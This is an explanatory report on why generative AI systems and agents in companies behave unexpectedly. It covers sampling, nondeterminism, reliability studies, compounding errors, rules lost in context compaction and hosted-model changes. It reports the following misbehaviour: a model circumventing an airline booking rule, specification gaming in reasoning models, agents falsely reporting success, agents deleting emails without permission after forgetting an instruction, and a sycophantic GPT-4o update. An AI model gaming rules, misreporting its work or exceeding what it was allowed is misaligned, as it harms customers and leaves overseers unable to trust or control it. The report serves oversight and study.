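# Unexpected behaviour of generative and autonomous AI in companies: causes, kinds and detection

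## How AI systems come to act in ways nobody planned

Unexpected behaviour in an AI system is behaviour that does not fit what people had reason to expect of it. This matters to companies because many of the systems that now answer their customers, write their software, order their stock and set their prices choose outputs by probability and respond to whatever they encounter, rather than following a fixed list of rules. Some surprises do damage, others go unnoticed, and a few improve on what the owner intended.

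### Programs, generative models and agents

Ordinary business software follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as refunding the delivery fee if a parcel is more than three days late and otherwise sending an apology. Bugs in such programs surprise their owners every day, but the same input normally leads to the same output, and an engineer can trace a wrong refund to the line of code that caused it. Earlier machine-learning systems were harder to interpret but still narrow. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Storey, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes them as decision models whose possible answers usually lie within known bounds. A credit-scoring model, for example, takes a fixed set of facts about a customer and returns a number.

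A generative model produces new content, such as text, images or program code. The companies that deploy one write instructions in ordinary language rather than a rule for each answer. The model responds to everything in its context, the text available to it when it answers, which includes those instructions, the conversation so far, any search results and stored notes. Storey and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict every way such a system may connect an input to an output.

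An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, choosing its own steps towards a goal. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for managers and researchers, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model produces text, which a program around it interprets as an action, such as a database search or a refund. A tool carries out the action, the result is added to the context, and the model produces its next piece of text. Small differences in wording can therefore have larger effects than they would in a chatbot's answer, where they change only what the customer reads. If an agent's database query selects records marked "active or pending" where another run selected only "active", every later step will work on a different set of records.

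### Three baselines

Behaviour is unexpected only relative to a baseline, an account of what the system should be expected to do. Companies use three baselines. The first is the system's past record, such as how often it issued refunds last quarter or which tools it normally uses. The second is its written instructions, which include policies, prompts and permissions. The third is the owner's intent, which covers everything the company wants from the system, including what nobody thought to write down. A departure is behaviour that does not fit the baseline used.

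The record is the easiest to use because it requires only logs, but a system can consistently do the wrong thing. Written instructions allow a line-by-line check, but they always leave gaps. Owners usually care most about intent, which is the hardest to measure because it is partly unwritten and two managers may disagree about it.

The same action can be acceptable by one baseline and unacceptable by another, as a test of Claude Opus 4.5 showed. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, describes the test of this since-replaced model in its system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The model played an airline's customer-service agent, with simulated customers and a written policy that prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. The graders expected the agent to refuse such changes, but it found two ways around the policy. One was to cancel the booking and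 make a new one for the dates the customer wanted, on the reasoning that this was not a "modification". The other was to move the passenger to a higher cabin, which the policy permitted for every ticket, and then change the flights, which the policy permitted for the higher cabin.

The model followed the literal instructions but clearly departed from the apparent intent of the rule, and the graders scored a failure. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic called the upgrade route insightful and legitimate, but granted that elsewhere a clever path around a constraint could count as gaming the rules. In the system card, it described the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *Claude Opus 4.5* by asking to whom the model was supposed to be aligned.

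The two workarounds should probably be judged differently. A passenger who upgrades pays for the flexibility that the cheap ticket lacked, and the airline may have written its rule to encourage such upgrades. Cancelling and rebooking is much closer to making the forbidden change under another name. The airline could have settled whether either was allowed by stating the rule's intent. When Anthropic added language to the policy saying that it was intended to prevent any path to a modification, the workarounds stopped.

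A departure may therefore be an error, a harmless variation or a better solution than the one the owner had in mind. Whether it is harmful is a separate question from whether it is unexpected. An agent that words the same correct reply in twenty ways departs from its record each time but harms nobody, while an agent that has wrongly rejected one type of warranty claim since launch matches its record and costs customers money every week. Hydari and Iqbal advise companies to separate variation in wording from variation in action, because only variation in action is likely to change cost, risk or a customer's treatment.

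### Sampling and temperature

Much of the variety begins in a single calculation. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, the model computes a score for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

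Here *z* is a token's score, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one. Sampling means picking the next token at random according to these probabilities. Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be picked, and lowering it makes them less likely. Temperature sampling is older than today's language models. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites work on it from 1985.

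Suppose a parcel company's support agent is answering a complaint about a late delivery and has only three possible continuations. Refunding the delivery fee scores 5, passing the case to a human colleague scores 3, and refunding the whole order scores 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 169.5. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of roughly 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Real systems spell out an action in several tokens, and two runs diverge at the first token that differs, but the arithmetic is the same.

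| Next action | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the delivery fee | 5 | 98.20% | 87.56% | 68.97% |
| Pass to a human colleague | 3 | 1.80% | 11.85% | 25.37% |
| Refund the whole order | 0 | 0.0045% | 0.59% | 5.66% |
| Whole-order refunds expected in 1,000 decisions | | 0.04 | 6 | 57 |

To sample, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the system refunds the fee if the number is below 0.8756, hands over the case if it is between 0.8756 and 0.9941, and refunds the whole order if it is higher. It therefore refunds the whole order in about six of every 1,000 decisions without any component failing, and the six customers need not have anything in common.

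Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles every score, to 10, 6 and 0, which widens the gaps between them. The whole-order refund becomes about 130 times rarer, at roughly one in 22,000 decisions, and the hand-over to a colleague drops from about one case in eight to one in 56. Fewer hand-overs may be unwelcome, since some of those cases presumably needed a human.

The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero because it would require dividing by zero, so developers treat that setting as an instruction to always take the most probable token. This removes the random draw but doesn't change the scores, so a model that gives its highest score to the wrong action will take that action on every such complaint. Answers can still vary with the load on the provider's servers and with what the agent's tools return.

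Companies cannot always set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model launched on 7 October 2026, can return an error. So can a request that uses either of two related settings, which exclude improbable tokens before one is drawn. According to a table that a customer compiled in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, generally do not accept these settings either. Companies that use these models have to control their behaviour by other means.

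### Four routes to an unplanned strategy

An unplanned strategy is a pattern of conduct that affects the business as if somebody had chosen it, whereas a single odd output is an incident. Such strategies commonly develop in four ways, and real cases often combine them.

Behaviour too rare to show up in a trial can become routine at high volume. Suppose a parcel company tests an AI agent on 100 complaints at temperature 1, and the agent refunds the whole order in about 0.59% of cases. The chance that the trial includes no such refund is about 55%, so the managers may well see nothing odd. When the agent goes on to handle 40,000 complaints a month, about 236 customers a month get all their money back. Some of them tell their friends, and the company now in effect has a generous refund policy for late parcels that nobody there approved.

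The general formula for the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* decisions is

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

where each *p* is the probability for one particular request. With the parcel company's 0.59% throughout, it reaches 99.7% after 1,000 decisions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this quantity to explain why testing misses things: developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In their experiments the probability also differed from one query to the next, and much of the risk often lay in the few queries most likely to trigger the behaviour. A pilot can thus be fairly large and still miss the problem, if none of its customers happened to phrase a complaint in the triggering way.

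A conventional program can take only the branches its programmers wrote, but an agent with ten tools and six steps has a million possible sequences of tool calls, even before counting the different inputs it could give each tool. For example, a wholesaler's dispatch agent might have to get two boxes to a shop by noon when every van is out. If an administrator has given it all the office travel tools, including the account staff use to book taxis, it might send the boxes by taxi, an option no one had planned for or ruled out. The owner will be pleased if the boxes hold printer paper for an important client, but the same step may break safety law if they hold solvents.

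The airline workarounds arose in this way. Anthropic reports that they persisted across several snapshots of the model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model had evidently become likely to produce them when given that policy and a distressed customer. More capable models may find more such workarounds, and their makers have begun to write advice with that in mind. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for its GPT-5.6 models says that they often don't need step-by-step instructions because they can infer a user's underlying goal. It also warns that they can be "proactive and persistent", and recommends stating which actions each kind of request authorises and requiring confirmation for purchases, destructive actions and anything that materially widens the task.

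An AI system can act in unplanned ways because its goal leaves something out. A telecoms company instructs its AI support agent to reduce the average time complaints stay open. The agent starts closing each complaint after its first reply, with a friendly invitation to reopen it, and the average falls from two days to an hour. The people who wrote the instruction had assumed that complaints would be closed only once they were solved.

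Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated goal by means its author did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score highly through unintended actions, five of them unrelated to coding. Every model they tested did so at non-negligible rates in most settings. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises reasoning tasks and is rewarded for success, raised the rate substantially. Countermeasures applied while the model was in use reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. The tasks were designed to contain loopholes, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary office work, but business goals have loopholes too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes, in its list of known patterns, agents that put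 a performance target ahead of legal, ethical or safety limits.

An agent also has trouble noticing, while it works, what its goal leaves out. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) examined a coding agent in the kind of software that companies use to manage stock, orders and accounts. When the agent used a wrong field name, the software returned an error and the agent could correct itself. When it made a poor business choice or broke a policy, the software usually accepted the entry. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. A company that relies on such reports may not learn of a mistake until a customer or an auditor finds it.

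AI systems can develop unplanned behaviour by adapting to feedback. For example, a restaurant chain's purchasing agent might happen to mark one fish order as urgent and receive the delivery a day early. While that exchange remains in its context, the agent marks the next orders urgent too. It then saves the tactic in its notes and keeps using it in later conversations. Kitchen managers rate early deliveries highly, and when engineers train the model further on those ratings, the model itself learns the tactic. The fish wholesalers' AI sales agents respond to the constant urgent orders by adding a surcharge. After a year, the chain pays more for its fish than its competitors do, though no manager approved the practice.

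Learning from context changes nothing in the model, so a company's system can start behaving differently while its version number stays the same. Schneider, Abraham and Meske (2024), in *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, go further and argue that people reconfigure a generative system by using it, so a company cannot fully specify in advance what it has to govern. Further training does change the model, possibly for the worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that training on feedback may reward work that looks correct instead of a finished task, and that even a small error in the learned goal can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

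Of these, the actions of other agents are the hardest to foresee. Storey and colleagues, drawing on older work about adaptive systems, connect this difficulty to feedback loops, in which a system's outputs return as its inputs and can amplify its existing behaviour. The restaurant chain could have tested its purchasing agent for months against a simulated wholesaler with fixed prices and never encountered the surcharge, because another company's software added it in response to the agent.

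## The same agent on the same task: changes between runs and over long runs

An AI system's behaviour can change even when its owner has changed nothing. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the US AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which they sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always took its most probable token, but it still gave 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared only 78 times.

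### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. The answers kept diverging, and by the 1,000th token there were 80 versions.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then rounds 1008 to 1010.

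This would do no harm if the additions always came in the same order, and on a given machine with a given workload they do. He's team multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. But a provider's server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the chip divides up the work differently for a small batch than for a large one. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums. With a small one, some cores would otherwise be idle, so several share a single long sum and add their partial totals at the end.

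The batch size therefore affects the order of the additions, which affects the rounding and slightly changes the scores the model gives to each possible next token. Usually this makes no difference, because one token is far ahead. When two tokens almost tie, it can change which comes first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. The number of other people using the server at that moment can therefore affect a customer's answer, although no information passes between customers.

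He's team rewrote the calculations so that the additions come in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slows the model down, though the team had not put much effort into optimising it. Producing 1,000 short answers on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds (about 60% longer than the standard software) after the team improved one component. A company that rents a model from a provider can't install the fix itself.

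Differences between runs can matter more when one model call feeds the next. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports tests of systems that remove personal details from medical records. Several set-ups were each run five times on identical inputs with the temperature at zero, and scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed details and false alarms. When one agent removed details and another audited the result, scores ranged from 0.890 to 0.942, with a standard deviation of 0.018, compared with 0.002 for a single prompt. The two set-ups used different models, so the extra steps may not fully explain the difference.

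### The Princeton study of reliability

Variation matters most to a company when it changes whether a task succeeds, which can be found only by running the same task several times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent issues refunds and changes or cancels bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

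The team set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it and kept the provider's defaults for reasoning models, which do not offer the setting. They then used twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions of reliability that they had drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

**Consistency** means doing the same thing when nothing has changed. The main metric is outcome consistency, which for a single task is

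$$C = (2p-1)^2$$

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Share *p* | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
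| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

An airline agent that approves the same refund request in three out of five runs scores 0.04 for consistency, while one that refuses it every time scores 1, even if the customer was entitled to the refund.

An agent's overall success rate is the average over all its tasks. Suppose one agent always completes six of ten types of request and always fails the other four, while another completes each type three times out of five. Both succeed 60% of the time, but the first scores 1.00 for consistency and the second 0.04. The first agent's manager can give the four failing types to human staff, but the second agent's manager can't do this because any request might fail.

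The formula in an early version of the paper mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The Princeton team's website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction and lists new scores, which run from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs of each task, an agent would score 0.87 if it got the same result every time on 80% of tasks and split four to one on the rest. It would score 0.55 if it split four to one on 70% of tasks and was consistent on the rest. The least accurate agent on the list, which succeeded on 16.7% of tasks, scored 0.80 because it failed most tasks on every run.

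The team also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. The tracker's similarity scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for kinds of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Resource use varied too, especially on GAIA. To show why this matters, the team gives the example of an agent that uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls on a request one day and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on the same request the next.

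**Robustness** means coping with small changes in conditions. The team gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and had another model rephrase each task five ways without changing its meaning. They divided each agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy to get a score. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rephrasing hurt some agents more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96 on the tracker. A customer who asks to "end my plan" may therefore get a different result from one who asks to "cancel my subscription".

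**Predictability** here means how well an agent's confidence indicates whether it is right. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right, and calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. A company that wants to send doubtful cases to a human also needs the agent to give lower ratings to the tasks it fails. An agent that rates every task at 70% and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't be used to choose which cases to check. Discrimination, which measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures, improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some models got worse.

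**Safety** covers how often an agent broke a rule and how much harm each violation could do. A language model judged both from the record of each run. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

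The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Across models released over 24 months, it improved only a little, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. On the tracker, an agent with 80.0% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.85, and one with 50.3% accuracy has 0.80. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs.

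The improvement was probably slow partly because many agents, including weak ones, already scored close to 1 for handling failing tools and changed formats, which left those components of the score little room to rise. But outcome consistency had plenty of room to improve, and it remained low for the newest models tested. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set-up of tools and instructions for each. It also ran agents at temperature zero, which may make them look more reliable than they would be at the higher settings some companies use to get better answers.

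Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but point out that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. Meanwhile, two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how safe they are to deploy.

They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that always offers the same ideas would score highly but be of little use, and an agent that explores several routes may find a better one or get round an unexpected obstacle. They therefore suggest that companies leave the similarity of routes out of the score for open-ended creative work. An advertising agency might want twenty different slogans from twenty runs, but still want the agent to stay within the client's budget every time.

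### Results for newer models

Evidence on models released since the Princeton tests is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild electronic circuits by experimenting with their pins, in two independent runs of 18 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 27.8% of the tasks in both runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33.3%. The average gap between an agent's two scores on the same task is a better measure of consistency, because the pass rates partly reflect how hard the tasks are. This gap was about 15 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Opus 5.5. When the agents received guidance on the circuit's function, the gaps fell to 11 and 7 points. Two other models had small gaps only because they scored near zero both times.

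Variation can also change a conclusion that a manager would act on. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed financial data and had to decide whether it showed that returns could be predicted. When given the same data twice, the models Opus, Sol and Terra contradicted their earlier conclusion 12%, 15% and 20% of the time, respectively. Rerunning the agent on unchanged data accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in a single conclusion. An investment firm that ran such an agent once would not know whether a second run would reach the opposite conclusion.

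A company that tracks only an agent's average score can miss changes between runs on individual tasks. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested ten models, run on the researchers' own machines, on 28 tasks with particle physics software. Over five repeats, a model's average score typically moved by little more than one percentage point. Yet in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task (17.5%), the result switched between pass and fail at least once.

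### How errors add up over a long task

Per-step reliability is the probability that an agent gets one step of a task right. If every step has the same reliability *r*, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, then the chance of completing a task of *H* steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = r^H$$

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right has about a 60% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake (0.95^10) and about an 8% chance of completing 50.

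| Per-step reliability | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent needs a per-step reliability of about 99.9% to finish nine out of ten 100-step tasks. An agent with 99% reliability per step would finish only 37% of those tasks but 90% of ten-step tasks, so a ten-step demonstration would hardly distinguish the two agents.

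Real agents do better than the formula predicts if they notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps and repairs half of those mistakes, its effective reliability per step is 97.5%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. Mistakes are easiest to repair when the software returns an error message, which it seldom does for a poor business decision.

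Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the formula on 10,664 runs by nine models. The tasks were synthetic. In one, the model kept track of several account balances through a series of operations. In another, it edited a short string of characters step by step. In the task closest to an agent's work, the model followed a hidden chain of links, using a tool at each one to find out where the next led. The formula fitted best of three curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

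Success rates fell most steeply on the chain task. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of two or four links, 87% of those with eight, and 13% of those with sixteen. If it had been equally reliable at every step, the formula would predict about 76% at sixteen links. Mittal found a likely reason in other long runs, where average accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and models rarely recovered after their first mistake. In a series of account balances, one wrong figure makes later figures wrong too, so the steps aren't independent.

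The models in the study were small or old. The three commercial ones, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were well behind the models that companies could buy in late 2026. The study's failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often current agents fail. The general pattern, in which success falls as tasks get longer and short tests do little to predict the drop, is more likely to apply to them.

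Mittal's projections for real work need more caution. The paper gives a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and uses the formula to project a success rate of 0.42 for tasks of eight steps and 0.24 for tasks of 100. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 0.02, and to the hundredth power it is effectively zero. No single value of *r* would produce both projections, because 0.42 at eight steps implies a per-step reliability of about 0.90, and 0.24 at 100 steps implies about 0.986.

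The most likely explanation is that Mittal applied the formula to each combination of model and task and then averaged the results, which is very different from applying it to the average. Suppose that 40% of the combinations had a per-step reliability of 0.995 and the other 60% had 0.35, for a mean of 0.61. At eight steps, the strong combinations would succeed 96% of the time and the weak ones almost never. The average success rate would be 0.38 at eight steps and 0.24 at 100 steps, both close to Mittal's figures.

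If this is right, the projection of 0.24 would be the average of a group in which a minority of agents finish most of their long tasks and the rest finish none, so it doesn't describe any particular agent. A company would learn more by testing its own agent on tasks of several lengths, because a curve fitted only to short tasks can miss a drop like the one Qwen2.5-72B showed between eight and sixteen links.

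### Simulated drift

Compounding describes the chance of finishing one task, while drift is a gradual change in behaviour over time. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that in systems where several agents work together, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting systems had a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

All of these figures come from simulations. Rath modelled 847 workflows using assumed characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, and also generated the labels marking answers as correct or incorrect. Rath states this in the methods section, but the paper's list of limitations refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation windows of up to 18 months, which could lead a reader to think that Rath had observed real systems. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence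 of how often or how badly real agents drift.

The paper is more useful as a source of ideas about what to look for. Rath distinguishes between agents gradually departing from their original purpose, losing coordination with each other, and developing new strategies. For example, a financial analysis agent might slowly move from describing risks to describing opportunities without being told to. One proposed cause is that an agent's earlier outputs remain in its context and become examples for its later ones, so one long-winded answer makes another more likely. This is plausible, but Rath's simulations can't establish it.

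### Rules lost when the context is shortened

An agent's behaviour can change during a long run because it loses instructions, and researchers have measured this cause directly. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and an agent that works for hours will eventually reach the limit. The program running the model then usually asks it to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent carries on without it.

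In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) began each session with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. A long series of harmless tasks followed, and then a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an external lawyer. Chen automatically checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, without carrying it out. Chen ran 1,323 sessions with seven models across all versions of the experiment.

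None of the models broke the rule while it was still in their context. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 sessions where the summary had dropped it, and in none of the 90 where the summary had kept it. These two figures include further versions of the experiment.

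GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when Chen gave it a summary with the rule removed, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also followed the rule in a long context that Chen had not shortened, so longer conversations alone don't explain the result.

Compaction raised the rate of rule-breaking by 50 percentage points for rules that the agent could learn only from the company, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write in English. The increase was only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway because of their training, such as deleting a live database or reading out a customer's social security number. A company that tested its agent only on obviously dangerous requests would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

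The effect of compaction also depends on where the company puts the rule. In a smaller test with three models, compaction did not increase rule-breaking when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that many programs keep in full. Rule-breaking rose by 50 points when the rule came as an ordinary user instruction, 45 when it was a note in the agent's memory, and 33 when it came from a tool.

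Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the losses were larger than they would be with a generous limit. As Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and rule-breaking rose from 7% to 28%. The sessions were also artificial, and Chen designed them so that the forbidden request came after the compaction.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a more familiar task. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Across a larger set of tests, mostly with open-weight models, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions.

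The losses are smaller in ordinary use. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. Summaries kept 81% of the 269 user instructions. The difference from Wang and colleagues' results probably comes from the material as well as the models, since Wang and colleagues placed a single instruction in a very long and often unrelated conversation. In the real sessions, too, the losses depended on the kind of instruction. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

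Salle and colleagues suggest a reason. An agent that forgets what it was building can look at the files it has already written, but a ban on touching a certain folder may be recorded only in the conversation. A summary can help the agent continue its task while leaving out the limits on how it may do so.

In the same study, three newer models worked for hours on rebuilding existing programs. To prevent cheating, three rules barred them from copying the original, basing their version on it, or using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth about two. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a rule that has been left out stays lost. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

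The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers forced more frequent compaction, so a company that judged an agent only by whether it finished its tasks would not have seen that the rules were gone. Agents in these runs began to break the rules before the first summary, so lost rules were not the only cause of cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in its summary.

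This complicates one of Rath's simulated remedies for drift, summarising an agent's history every 50 turns, which reduced drift by about half in the simulation. In a real agent, regular summaries would clear away clutter but could also delete the instructions that kept the agent within its limits. When Chen repeated compaction four times, the rate of rule-breaking rose from zero to 78%.

Asking for better summaries helps only somewhat. Salle and colleagues' prompt already instructed the model to keep constraints that should persist, and it still lost them. Storing the rules separately works better. Wang and colleagues used a second process to collect a user's instructions and add them to every new summary, which preserved more than 90% of the instructions. Chen's version put the exact wording of each rule back after every compaction, which reduced rule-breaking to zero in the main tests and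 added about 47 tokens. Agents with restored rules still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed.

Restoring a rule doesn't always make the agent follow it, though. When the first message after compaction repeated Wang and colleagues' instruction not to act, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The summary it was working from had already described the task as deleting unwanted mail.

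## Hosted models that changed under their customers

The changes described so far happen while an agent runs on a fixed model. But many companies use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and answers requests over the internet. The provider may retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions in a product such as a chatbot, or alter the serving system, meaning the hardware and software that turn each request into an answer. Any of these can make a company's system behave differently than before, even though the company's own logs show no change.

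### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to replace GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with an updated version. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that over the weekend users noticed the model agreeing with them too readily and praising them at length. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

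OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers according to several scores, called reward signals, including ones for correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

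The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said it felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update based on the user trial. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to finding flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, which were close to the signal the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it.

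OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over problems of behaviour or personality, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a company whose staff noticed odd answers that weekend had little to suggest that an update was the cause.

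### Faults in the serving system

Anthropic's models got worse in August 2025 without any retraining. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults in how the company served them.

From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context. This affected only 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Customers whose requests had gone to the wrong servers were likely to be sent there again, so some had a run of bad answers while others had none.

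On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious errors.

The remaining fault sometimes excluded the most probable token. In the earlier example of the parcel company at temperature 1, this would rule out refunding the delivery fee, which is the right action in most cases. The agent would instead refund the whole order for about 5% of complaints, up from 0.6%, and pass the rest to a human colleague. Anthropic had noticed a version of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut failed only for certain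 batch sizes and model configurations, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

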